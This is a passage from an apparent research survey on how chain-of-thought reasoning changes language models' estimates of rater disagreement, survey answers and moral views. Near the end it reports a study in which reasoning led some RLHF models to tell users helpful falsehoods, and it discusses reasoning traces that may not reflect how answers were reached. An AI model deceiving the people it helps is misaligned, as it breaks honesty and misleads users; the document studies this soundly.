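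### A better forecast is not a change of view

The results so far concern a model's estimates of what raters will say, which can improve while the model's own answers stay the same. Jang and colleagues found a large gap between the two. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls, although it gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution. Over five such tasks, the average error of the sampled answers was 0.52. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 0.43, while asking for a description reduced it to 0.03. Describing the distribution was easy here because the prompt contained it. The gap was smaller but still large on 100 opinion-survey questions, where the model had to know something about people. The error was 0.22 for descriptions and 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as a series of different people.

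Ni and colleagues' repeated samples suggest that reasoning can make a model's answers somewhat more varied. For the 14B, 32B and 70B models prompted without rated examples, the average gap on high-disagreement items fell from 0.46 to 0.39 when the models reasoned before each of their ten answers. A gap near 0.5 on these items means that the model gave nearly the same label every time, so the drop must mean that CoT made the answers vary more. For the 8B model, the gap rose on all five questions. The prompt asked for the label that most raters would choose, so these answers aren't the models' own opinions.

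### Other tests, and newer models

Other researchers have had less success with CoT. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), two models predicted how people would answer survey questions. CoT improved the predictions of OLMo-2-7B Instruct fairly consistently, but it improved those of Claude 3.5 v2, the better model overall, only in some settings.

When the prompt named a social group, Claude's reasoning sometimes led it to exaggerate. Asked how much people know about science, it wrote that men generally report more confidence in their scientific knowledge than women, and then predicted a distribution more skewed than the real one. The generalisation may be true, but writing it down seems to have made Claude give it too much weight. Something similar could happen with sarcasm if a model wrote that friends often tease each other and then overestimated how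 many raters would hear teasing in a plain "hi".

In the study by Ni and colleagues, CoT without rated examples reduced the gap on random items for all five questions in the smallest model and the two largest. The 32B model, which is between them in size, improved on only two questions. These findings don't fit the pattern that the results above might suggest, in which CoT mainly helps weaker models.

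CoT shows even less sign of a benefit when models simulate people instead of predicting percentages. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports no significant difference between CoT and direct prompting, and the CoT answers clustered heavily on particular options. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, describes the evidence on reasoning as mixed and cites only Ni and colleagues for the finding that CoT helps RLHF models.

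No one appears to have repeated the comparison on models released in 2026. Inoshita and colleagues come closest, since they used one of the same datasets and cite the study as the most directly related work. But they told their models to return only a list of emotions, and they leave CoT prompting to future research. Grief-Albert and colleagues included a stronger 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, which predicted survey answers better than any other model in their study. Its error was 0.142, compared with 0.271 for giving every answer the same probability. CoT may help such a model less than it helped the 2024 models because there is less error left to remove, but that is also untested.

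## How reasoning text changes the spread of a model's answers

CoT prompting could change a model's answer about Steve's "hi" in two opposite ways. Writing out the reasoning might lead the model to consider a reading it would miss in a quick answer, such as a flat echo of Steve's enthusiasm, and then to allow for raters who heard it that way. Or it might commit the model to one reading. Once the model has written "this is an ordinary greeting, so the reply is not sarcastic", it gives little probability to the answer "sarcastic". Researchers call this second effect "sharpening", meaning that a model's probability concentrates on one answer after it has reasoned.

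In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) turned items from an existing test of everyday reasoning into 210 pairs of sentences, such as "The tire on my bike was flat" and "I pumped air into the tire". For each pair, 25 to 30 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely the second sentence was, given the first. Eight reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each question 30 times. In 90 of the 100 reasoning traces the researchers read, the model considered alternatives. Kimi K2, for example, noted that the cyclist might replace the tube, take the bike to a shop or not fix it at all.

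The models' answers still varied far less than people's. Gemini 3's scores were less spread out than the human scores on all 210 pairs, and the models rarely gave scores near the middle of the scale. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, didn't fix this. The models often started to produce endless random text before their answers became as varied as people's.

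A single model would have difficulty matching the human spread, since one person asked the same question 30 times would probably also vary less than 30 different people. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought them closer to the human spread, but not all the way. Kamath and colleagues also didn't test the models without reasoning, so their results can't show that reasoning narrowed the answers. The results do show that a model can list other possibilities and then give much the same number every time.

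### One trace or many

The amount of sharpening depends on whether one looks at a single trace or at many. Suppose that, without reasoning, a model gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.4. With reasoning, it writes ten different traces. Six conclude that the reply is sincere, which leaves "sarcastic" with a probability of 0.01, and four conclude the opposite, which leaves it with 0.99. Each trace has removed nearly all the uncertainty, but across the ten traces the model still answers "sarcastic" about 40% of the time. The variance splits into two parts:

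total variance = average variance within a trace + variance between traces

In this example, the total spread of 0.24 is the sum of 0.01 within traces and 0.23 between them. A researcher who reads the model's probabilities after one trace sees only the 0.01 and may conclude that the model has become certain, but sampling many traces shows the full 0.24. If all ten traces had reached the same verdict, the total would also have fallen to 0.01, and the model's answers would really have lost most of their spread.

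In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the part of the spread that occurs within a single reasoning trace. They studied models used as judges, which rate chatbot answers in place of people. GPT-4o and three smaller models scored answers from 1 to 9, either straight away or after a brief explanation. The researchers then used the probability of each score to find the most likely score and the mean. If a judge puts 0.6 on a score of 7 and 0.4 on 8, the most likely score is 7 and the mean is 7.4. For another answer, it might put 0.9 on 7 and 0.1 on 8. The most likely score is still 7, but the mean is 7.1, which shows that the judge leans towards the first answer.

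CoT narrowed the spread in every setting where the spread was reported. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time on RewardBench, a widely used set of paired answers, the standard deviation of its scores was about 0.8 points without CoT and about 0.3 with it.

CoT often made the judges worse at picking the answer that people preferred. When Wang and colleagues used the mean score, judges were more accurate without CoT in 30 of 40 cases, across four models, two ways of presenting the answers and five sets of items. The losses from CoT were mostly in the smaller models. On RewardBench, dropping CoT raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 72.7% to 79.3%, but that of GPT-4o only from 87.4% to 88.0%. With the most likely score instead of the mean, dropping CoT helped Llama less, raising its accuracy from 69.6% to 72.2%. That fits the sharpening explanation, because CoT mostly removes information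 from the less likely scores, which are not used when only the most likely score counts.

CoT mostly helped when the judge picked the better of two answers without scoring them. It helped Prometheus 2 7B, a model built for judging, the most: accuracy on one dataset was 75.4% with CoT and 33.4% without. GPT-4o on RewardBench was the exception. Wang and colleagues suggest that direct comparison is harder for small models, so they gain more from the reasoning than they lose from the narrower spread.

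These accuracy figures are little help in judging how the models handle items that divide people, since each item has one preferred answer, and for one of the two datasets the researchers kept only the comparisons on which the human judges were unanimous. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues used 961 comparisons with more than one human judge to check whether the model's scores were more spread out where people disagreed. GPT-4o's scores tracked human disagreement only weakly, and slightly less with CoT (correlations of 0.19 to 0.21) than without it (0.24 to 0.27). CoT had no consistent effect on Llama.

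### Seven models before and after reasoning

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of seven open reasoning models before and after reasoning. The models have 20 to 70 billion parameters and include versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The items came from ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 labels per item. In two of its three parts, MNLI and SNLI, the options are entailment, neutral and contradiction. In the third, αNLI, the task is to choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

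The researchers read the first-token probabilities for the options before any reasoning and again after the full trace. The table gives averages over the seven models. Accuracy is how often the model's top answer was the raters' most common label. Divergence is Jensen-Shannon divergence, where lower is better.

| Task | Accuracy, before → after | Divergence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.645 → 0.649 | 0.085 → 0.078 |
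| SNLI | 0.660 → 0.767 | 0.134 → 0.121 |
| αNLI | 0.819 → 0.877 | 0.102 → 0.087 |

Divergence fell in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions involved ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, whose divergence rose from 0.077 to 0.083 on MNLI and from 0.124 to 0.127 on SNLI. It started closer to the raters than any other model on both tasks, so it had the least room to improve.

Accuracy and divergence didn't always improve together. On MNLI, five of the seven models became less accurate after reasoning, and the average stayed level only because gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.437 to 0.672. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 0.688 to 0.644 while its divergence improved from 0.093 to 0.080. This can happen because accuracy depends only on the model's top answer. If raters split 48–42–10, a model that switches its top answer from the first label to the second loses all credit for accuracy, even though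 its distribution may have barely changed.

The "before" readings may make reasoning look more useful than it is. They were taken by forcing immediate answers from models trained to reason first, which would rarely answer that way in normal use. The jump by gpt-oss-20b probably reflects its poor starting point more than any special ability to read ambiguous sentences. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about RLHF models, which can answer immediately.

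### One model's reasoning in another model

Any improvement could come from the content of the reasoning or from how a particular model responds to it. Chen and colleagues separated the two by giving each model the reasoning traces from all seven models, including its own, and recording its answers again. This produced a grid of 49 scores for each task and measure, with rows for the models given the traces and columns for the models that generated them.

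They then used an analysis of variance, which asks how much of the difference between the 49 scores goes with the rows and how much with the columns. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the reading model + effect of the trace + remainder

Suppose we had only two models and two sets of traces. If accuracy were 0.60 with the first set and 0.70 with the second for both models, the traces would explain 100% of the variance in accuracy. If divergence were 0.07 for one model and 0.09 for the other with either set, the model would explain 100% of the variance in divergence.

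The real grids came surprisingly close to these extremes. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of variance that the trace explains, and the second is the share that the reading model explains. "Ranking" is a correlation based only on the order in which the model and the raters put the options.

| Task | Accuracy | Ranking | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.5% / 0.1% | 13.1% / 71.1% | 8.7% / 83.3% |
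| SNLI | 98.6% / 0.2% | 3.3% / 81.7% | 22.2% / 67.7% |
| αNLI | 99.4% / 0.1% | 99.4% / 0.1% | 15.2% / 76.9% |

The top answer therefore depends on the reasoning text, while the spread of the remaining probability depends mostly on the model reading it. In the example of the woman on a bench wearing headphones, the question is whether she is listening to music. If a trace concludes that she might or might not be, practically any model that reads it will put "neutral" first. Whether "entailment" or "contradiction" comes second, and by how much, depends more on the model. αNLI has only two options, so the top answer determines the full ranking. Ranking and accuracy are then effectively the same measure, which is why the trace explains 99.4% of both.

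Chen and colleagues also cut the traces into ten parts and asked for an answer after each one. On MNLI, the trace explained 38% of the variance in accuracy after eight parts, 65% after nine and 99.5% after the last. Its share of the variance in divergence rose only from 8.5% to 8.7% at the end. The traces they print end with verdicts such as "So, A must be the correct choice" and rarely say how plausible the other options are. Much of the 99.5% may reflect models copying a stated conclusion. The researchers didn't test traces with the verdict removed, so it is unclear how much the argument before it contributes.

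Reasoning lowered divergence almost everywhere, but differences between traces explain only 8.7% of the variance in divergence on MNLI. This is because every score in the final grid comes from a model that has read a trace, so the analysis compares traces with each other, not with the absence of a trace. If all seven sets of traces lowered divergence by the same amount, they would explain none of the variance. The percentages also don't measure how large the differences are. When the models read their own traces on MNLI, their divergences ranged only from 0.072 to 0.083, so which model reads the trace explains most of a small amount of variation.

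### Flat and peaked probabilities

The divergence results depend heavily on how Chen and colleagues turned the models' scores into probabilities. They divided each score by the sum of the scores for all the options. The usual method, which a model also uses to choose its next token, takes the exponential of each score first, but they thought this would distort the spread. Suppose the scores for the three labels are 30, 25 and 20 (invented numbers, though the paper reports that scores were typically above 10). Their method gives 40%, 33% and 27%, while the usual method gives 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing. Their measure therefore shows a fairly even spread for a model that would give the first answer practically every time.

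Nearly flat distributions do fairly well on divided items. Against raters who split 60–30–10, a program that gave each label a third would have a divergence of 0.08, about the same as the MNLI averages above. (The paper's appendix defines the measure as the Jensen-Shannon distance. But a distance of 0.08 would put the models almost as close to the raters as a second group of 100 people, which is hard to believe of flat distributions, so the figures are probably divergences.)

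If the models' distributions started out too flat, reasoning could bring them closer to the raters' by making them more peaked. Chen and colleagues describe CoT as progressively concentrating probability on the most likely answer. The fall in divergence may therefore come from this concentration rather than from the models taking more readings into account.

Exponentials lead to the opposite problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, used them to read immediate answers to SNLI and MNLI items that had five raters each. GPT-4o's top answer matched the raters' on 85.5% of the SNLI items, but its average KL divergence from their distributions was 1.75. Giving each of the three labels equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 1.58, even with base-2 logarithms, which give larger values than natural ones. On that readout, GPT-4o was so overconfident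 that equal probabilities would have matched the raters better, and further sharpening would be expected to worsen the match.

The finding that the reading model matters most is better supported. Dividing scores by their sum can create false differences between models, because adding 10 to all of a model's scores would make its distribution look flatter without changing anything it writes. Exponentials don't have this flaw, and when the researchers used a softened version of them on MNLI, the reading model still explained 77% of the variance in divergence and the trace 13%. The ranking results don't depend on the conversion.

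### RLVR models and longer reasoning

If reasoning tends to settle on one answer, models trained to reason at length might be especially bad at predicting disagreement. Ni and colleagues tested this by comparing each RLHF model with an RLVR model built on the same base. They asked the models for the share of raters who would say yes, which the studies above did not do. The averages below cover five models of each kind and all five questions, using prompts without rated examples.

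| | Gap, random items | Gap, high-disagreement items |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF without CoT | 0.254 | 0.260 |
| RLHF with CoT | 0.235 | 0.211 |
| RLVR | 0.228 | 0.246 |

Across 50 settings, half of them with rated examples, the RLVR models won 62% of comparisons on the gap for random items but only 18% on the gap for high-disagreement items. They won 36% on majority-label F1 and 40% on VarCorr, though the VarCorr difference wasn't statistically significant.

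The 18% figure matches the model-by-model results only if each RLVR model is compared with the better of its RLHF partner's two scores, with and without CoT, which is a harder test than comparing it with either score alone. In separate comparisons, the RLVR models win 11 out of 50 against RLHF models with CoT and 25 out of 50 against RLHF models without it. So on divided items, the RLVR models did about as well as RLHF models that answered immediately, and fell behind only when the RLHF models used CoT. The comparison can't show that the RLVR models would have done better had they reasoned less, although according to the paper's abstract, RLVR-style reasoning "degrades performance in disagreement modeling".

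Adding more reasoning didn't help much either. Ni and colleagues made RLVR models keep reasoning by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", a method that improves results in mathematics. They tested one and two extensions in 40 settings, which left out the largest model, and compared the results on four measures. The only statistically significant result among the eight comparisons was that the gap on random items improved in 65% of settings after one extension. Similarly, when Kamath and colleagues tested newer models on 30 of their sentence pairs, switching from low to high reasoning effort never significantly changed a model's median score.

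The 40 hate speech posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 disagreed most may explain the RLVR models' results. Ni and colleagues report that in 85% of these cases, R1, the RLVR model, focused on the annotation guideline and assumed that all raters would apply it the same way. If a post contained no slurs or profanity, R1 typically predicted that nobody would call it hate speech. It didn't treat "the left" as a protected group, so it didn't count a post gloating about the left "freaking out" over a Supreme Court retirement as hate speech. The equivalent reasoning about Steve's "hi" would be that a one-word greeting contains no mockery, so every rater will give it a 1.

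V3's predictions were closer to an even split than R1's in 87.5% of these cases. That would help V3 on items where raters were divided and hurt it on the many random items where they agreed, which matches the table. Stricter application of the guideline does not fully explain R1's predictions. Ni and colleagues found that RLVR models tended to give high hate speech scores to posts that opposed abortion or expressed patriotism, though raters generally agreed that these were not hate speech.

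Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code, where questions have one right answer, teaches models to look for the part of a prompt that leaves least room for argument. That is plausible, but differences in the prompts may also have contributed. The paper says the two kinds of model were prompted identically, yet according to its appendix, only the RLHF models with CoT were told to reason about "the clarity or ambiguity" of the post. The RLVR models were asked for a percentage and no explanation, and reasoned because they always do. The instruction about ambiguity could account for some of V3's discussion of how different people might react. The result also might not hold for every use of RLVR, since developers can reward a model for matching survey answers.

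### Committing to an answer or to a percentage

Reasoning brought models closer to raters in one study and made judges less accurate in another. In a third, the models trained most heavily to reason did poorly on items that divided raters. Some of this conflict arises because Chen and colleagues compared a model with itself before and after reasoning, while Ni and colleagues compared different models. An RLVR model could predict raters better after reasoning than before and still do worse than an RLHF model with CoT.

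The tasks also differ. Nearly all ChaosNLI items are contested, so spreading probability across several answers is often correct. Wang and colleagues scored their judges on items with a clear winner, where the spread was useful because it recorded slight preferences that a single score would hide.

How the prediction is read from the model probably matters most. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues looked at the probabilities of the answers themselves after a single trace. If that trace ends with "the reply is not sarcastic", sharpening removes the other answers, and with them any sign that people might disagree. With Ni and colleagues' prompt, a trace can end with "about 60% of raters would call this sarcastic". The model may put just as much probability on its final token, but that token describes a split among raters, so the sharpening doesn't harm the prediction. This would explain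 how CoT can sharpen a model's answers and still improve an RLHF model's estimates of how raters divide.

The RLVR results fit this account. When Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely label instead of a percentage and took ten samples, the RLVR models beat the RLHF models on majority-label F1 in 62.5% of settings, compared with 36% when they asked for percentages. A more direct test would be to rewrite the endings of Chen and colleagues' traces to state a split, such as 60–30–10, instead of a single label. If the text then controlled the whole distribution as firmly as it controls the top answer, the limit would come from how the traces end rather than from reasoning itself.

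## Reasoning when the model answers for a named group or for itself

The models discussed so far mostly estimated how a set of raters would split. A model can also answer as a particular person or group would, or give its own answers, which may not match people's.

Reasoning seems to help models answer for other people, at least when the models were trained with rewards for getting those people's answers right. There is much less evidence that reasoning changes the models' own answers, or that it brings them closer to people's.

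### Answering for a group

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) uses two datasets to test how well models answer from a given perspective. OpinionQA has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, along with the answers of various groups of Americans. The model is given a question and a group and must pick the group's most common answer. For example, if the question is whether the government should do more for people in need and the group is liberals, the correct answer is that it should provide more assistance. Value Kaleidoscope pairs situations, such as stealing food to feed orphans, with values, such as the right to life. The model must decide whether the value supports the act, opposes it or does neither.

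The researchers compared several ways of getting two small models to do this. Zero-shot CoT involved no training. In direct fine-tuning, the models learned to give the right answer without reasoning. In another version, they learned to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4.1 mini or, for Value Kaleidoscope, reasons written by people. With RLVR, the models wrote their own reasoning and were rewarded only for a correct final answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with Llama 3 8B first and Qwen2.5 7B second.

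| Method | OpinionQA | Value Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | 53.5 / 55.7 | 62.4 / 65.5 |
| Direct fine-tuning, no reasoning | 67.7 / 69.4 | 77.1 / 78.8 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning | 65.8 / 66.1 | 76.9 / 76.1 |
| Fine-tuning on human reasons | not tested | 78.7 / 79.4 |
| RLVR | 72.3 / 70.2 | 81.1 / 81.3 |

RLVR did best throughout, and both small models overtook GPT-4.1, which scored 66.3% on OpinionQA and 76.5% on Value Kaleidoscope using zero-shot CoT. But these results don't show the effect of CoT prompting, because no untrained model answered without it. Llama scored 53.5% with CoT, but it might have scored higher or lower if it had answered immediately.

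RLVR beat direct fine-tuning by 0.8 to 4.6 points, but this lead is also hard to credit to reasoning alone, because the two methods differ both in whether the model reasons and in how it learns. RLVR lets a model attempt each question several times, which Zhang and colleagues think works like having extra data. On OpinionQA, Llama with RLVR needed only 25–30% of the training examples to match the other methods. Imitating synthetic reasoning did slightly worse than learning the answers alone in all four comparisons, so adding reasoning to the training didn't guarantee a benefit.

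### The same people, with and without reasoning

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) compared models' answers with and without reasoning, a comparison missing from the OpinionQA results, though they studied individuals instead of groups. They gave three open models the survey answers of 500 people in Germany, then had the models answer 183 other questions as each person would.

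They scored the answers mainly by accuracy and correlation. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, so a model that predicted a 1 from all four raters of Steve's "hi" would score 0.85, even though rater A813 gave a 3. Correlation measures whether the model gives higher answers for the people who answered higher, and it would be zero for a model that predicted a 1 for everybody. The figures below are averages over ten versions of the background information, which varied in length and format.

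| Model | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | Correlation, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.39 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.38 |

Reasoning helped two of the three models tell people apart, but hardly affected how close their answers were on average. Qwen3 and Ministral 3 have separately trained versions for reasoning and for direct answers, so their results mix the effects of reasoning and training. Only Gemma 4 was the same model in both conditions, and an instruction in the prompt made it reason. Its rise from 0.40 to 0.44 is therefore the cleanest estimate here of the effect of CoT prompting when a model answers for a particular person.

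### Reasoning that doesn't reveal the answer

If reasoning helps a model take someone's perspective, the reasoning should point to the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet a question and Llama's reasoning, but not the group or value Llama was answering for, and asking Claude to choose an answer. They counted the reasoning as faithful if Claude chose the same answer as Llama.

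On OpinionQA, Llama's reasoning passed 79.1% of the time before training and 94.6% after Llama learned to imitate synthetic reasoning. RLVR produced the most accurate version of Llama, but that version's reasoning looked the least faithful, passing only 70.3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues offer the benign explanation that RLVR encouraged the model to consider several points of view, which made its own position harder to make out. They read 20 of the traces that failed the test on Value Kaleidoscope, and all 20 contained phrases such as "on the other hand" or "with reservations".

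That may be right, but the evidence comes from Value Kaleidoscope, where the reasoning passed 77.3% of the time after RLVR and 77.1% before any training, so there was no drop to explain. The researchers also don't report whether the untrained model's failed traces contained the same phrases. A less favorable possibility is that Llama learned which answers go with which groups, and its reasoning got worse because the reward depended only on the final answer.

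The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it only measures whether a reader can recover the answer from the text. A trace that begins "As a liberal" and states its verdict would pass easily, even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Testing whether the reasoning affects the answer requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too. Chen, Hu and colleagues came closer to this when they swapped traces between models, and the top answer did follow the text.

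### Training a model on one person's answers

Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American survey respondents. The prompt named only the country, so the model had to work out a person's politics from that person's answers to other questions. During reinforcement learning, each response earned a reward made up of three parts:

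reward = 0.25 × format + 0.01 × length + correctness

Correctness is 1 if the answer matches the person's and 0 otherwise. Format is the number of layout tags in the right place, up to four. Length is minus the number of tokens by which the reasoning misses a target length. A perfect layout therefore raises the reward as much as a correct answer does, and reasoning that is 100 tokens too long lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. As in the OpinionQA experiment, the reward does not depend on whether the person would make those arguments.

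The full method first fine-tunes the model on written arguments for the person's known answers, to teach it the format and give it content to draw on, and then applies reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the arguments for the Swiss and American data. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the possible answers so that rare answers count as much as common ones. Random guessing would score 50 on the Swiss questions, which had two options, and 33 on the others, which also had a neutral option.

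| Method | Swiss candidates | German parties | US respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's answers in the prompt, no training | 56.0 | 28.2 | 23.2 |
| ORPO (preference training) | 43.5 | 43.3 | 34.8 |
| Fine-tuning on arguments | 63.4 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 55.1 | 37.3 | 34.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.9 | 52.5 | 40.7 |

This comparison doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's title, because the only methods that didn't train the model to reason, ORPO and putting the person's answers in the prompt, were weak baselines. Llama did worse than random guessing on the German and American questions when the person's answers were in the prompt. ORPO scored about 24 on the Swiss yes/no questions with each of the study's other two models, less than half the score for random guessing, which suggests something went wrong with the training.

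The fine-tuned model is a much stronger baseline, but it also writes out its reasoning, so comparing it with the full method measures the benefit of adding reinforcement learning, not the benefit of reasoning. Adding reinforcement learning improved results in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, typically by a few points. Four of these gains remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Berdoz and colleagues repeated the same questions for the same people, so the tests account only for randomness in the models' answers. They don't show whether the gains would hold for other candidates or respondents.

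It is also unclear how much data the method needs. The researchers say that reasoning needs large datasets to work, and for five of the six German parties, accuracy rose as they increased the training data toward the full 646 to 760 questions per party. Few individuals have answered that many political questions. But the researchers varied the amount of data only for the full method, so the experiment doesn't show how much data reinforcement learning needs before it improves on fine-tuning. The Swiss results suggest that it may not need much, since all three models gained 3 to 4 points with just 48 questions per candidate.

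The traces suggest that models can learn a person's conclusions without learning how the person thinks. On whether it is a big problem if some people have more of a chance in life than others, Llama's reasoning before training was that everyone deserves an equal shot. After training on a conservative American's answers, its reasoning was that some inequality is necessary as an incentive, though everyone should have opportunities to improve themselves. That argument is at least recognisable, but in another case a model supported same-sex marriage with a trace that digressed into the need for prostitution-free areas.

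### What the training rewards

RLVR models trained mainly on mathematics and code did poorly at predicting how raters disagree, but the results above show that the same kind of training makes models better at matching survey answers when it rewards them for doing so. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reports a similar gain for personal preferences. A 4-billion-parameter model, rewarded for fitting its responses to a user's preferences, scored 53.8% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat.

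The training prompts matter as well as the reward. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on mathematics problems, then scored how consistently they stayed in character in a role-play. Ordinary RLVR lowered the score from 3.19 to 3.06. When the researchers added personas to the prompts but still rewarded only correct answers, the score rose to 3.41. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems lowered the score more than RLVR did, to 2.53.

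RLVR on survey answers doesn't necessarily fix the problem with predicting disagreement, though. OpinionQA rewards a model for naming a group's most common answer. If 55% of liberals choose one option and 45% choose another, the model gets the most reward by always choosing the first, just as it would if 95% chose it. The reward therefore doesn't train the model to distinguish a narrow majority from a large one.

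Newer models still struggle with that difference. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six recent models played real survey respondents and decided whether construction of a plant should resume. They could usually tell which of two demographic or political groups was more in favour, but their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Teaching a model how a group divides would require rewarding it for matching the distribution of answers.

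### The model's own views

When nobody tells a model whose perspective to take, reasoning could make its views more stable, change them, or bring them closer to people's. Most recent research deals with the first two.

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested stability with about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on controversies described in Wikipedia. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. Another language model rates how well the two responses agree, from −2 to 2, and the researchers convert the average to a scale from 0 to 100. A model that argues for whatever the prompt suggests gets a low score. Four models had versions with and without reasoning.

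| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42.9 | 57.4 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 34.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.2 | 49.3 |

The reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models were much more consistent than the non-reasoning versions. Refusals don't explain the difference, since both versions refused less than 2% of the time. But the reasoning versions were trained separately, so the training may explain it instead. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee a stable view. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini both reason at length but scored only about 12.

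Consistency is different from closeness to people. A model that defended sweatshops every time would get a perfect consistency score, even if few people agreed with it. It would lose points if it sometimes defended them and sometimes condemned them, even if that matched the split in public opinion.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) had five models from 2025 and 2026 judge 100 moral scenarios, such as trolley problems and pandemic triage, with reasoning mode on and off (or at its minimum, for Gemini). The yes/no verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes may be chance, because models sometimes gave different verdicts when Madur repeated a question in the same mode. Claude's result is also weak evidence about long reasoning, because Claude used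 only 33 reasoning tokens on average.

Reasoning seemed to bring the models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they disagreed. The average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, though the result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Madur didn't collect human verdicts, so the models may have converged on a common human view or on one that few people hold.

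### Earlier tests against human judgments

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) wanted to replace the human preferences that RLHF needs with a language model's own. They asked Google's PaLM 2 which of two texts was better and checked how often it agreed with a human rater. When PaLM 2 explained its thinking first, agreement rose from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries, from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpful replies and from 69.4% to 70.6% on harmless ones.

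These gains of one to two points depended on the prompt. With more detailed rating instructions, CoT added 0.6 points on summaries, 0.2 on helpfulness and nothing on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues also added examples of reasoning, which weakened the effect of CoT. With two examples in the detailed prompt, agreement fell from 78.0% to 76.8% on summaries and from 70.1% to 69.2% on harmlessness.

The version of PaLM 2 in these tests was trained to follow instructions, but without reinforcement learning, so it wasn't an RLHF model. We can also learn little from the test about contested items, because the researchers kept only the summaries on which the human rater had expressed a strong preference.

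Later work on models as judges is less favourable to CoT. In the study by Wang, Zhang and Choi, CoT usually made judges less accurate when the researchers compared the judges' mean scores. But it mostly helped when judges simply picked the better of two answers, as PaLM 2 did in the earlier study, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to.

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, asked how CoT affects the balance between two values. In their main experiment, a model plays a guide who helps tourists choose mushrooms. The guide knows how much each colour and pattern adds to the taste, and can tell the tourist one thing. If spots are worth +1, "Spots are +1" is true. "Spots are +2" is false, but it may steer the tourist even more firmly to the best mushroom. The researchers assumed that the guide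 tries to maximise

λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

and estimated λ from the model's statements. A guide with a λ of 0 cares only about the truth, and one with a λ of 1 cares only about the tourist's choice.

CoT clearly raised λ in four of the seven models. It rose from 0.50 to 0.85 in the RLHF version of Mixtral and from 0.68 to 0.90 in the RLHF version of Llama 2. These models told more falsehoods when they reasoned, and more of the falsehoods were helpful. They seem to have reasoned about what the tourist needed at the expense of what was true. RLHF itself had made both models more honest and more helpful, so CoT wasn't undoing damage from RLHF here. GPT-4 was always truthful with or without CoT, and its λ barely changed (0.35 to 0.32).

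In a second experiment, the guide could either make a given statement or stay silent. CoT had a weaker effect there, and it made GPT-4 Turbo more honest. This greater honesty may have made the model less like people, who were more willing to make a false statement the more it would help. GPT-4 Turbo with CoT showed this pattern only when the prompt told it to focus on being helpful.

Evidence from newer models is only indirect. Madur asked models to name the ethical framework behind each verdict, such as utilitarianism. With reasoning, the named framework changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios, more often than the verdict did. But these changes largely cancelled out, so the models' overall use of each framework shifted by no more than about five percentage points.

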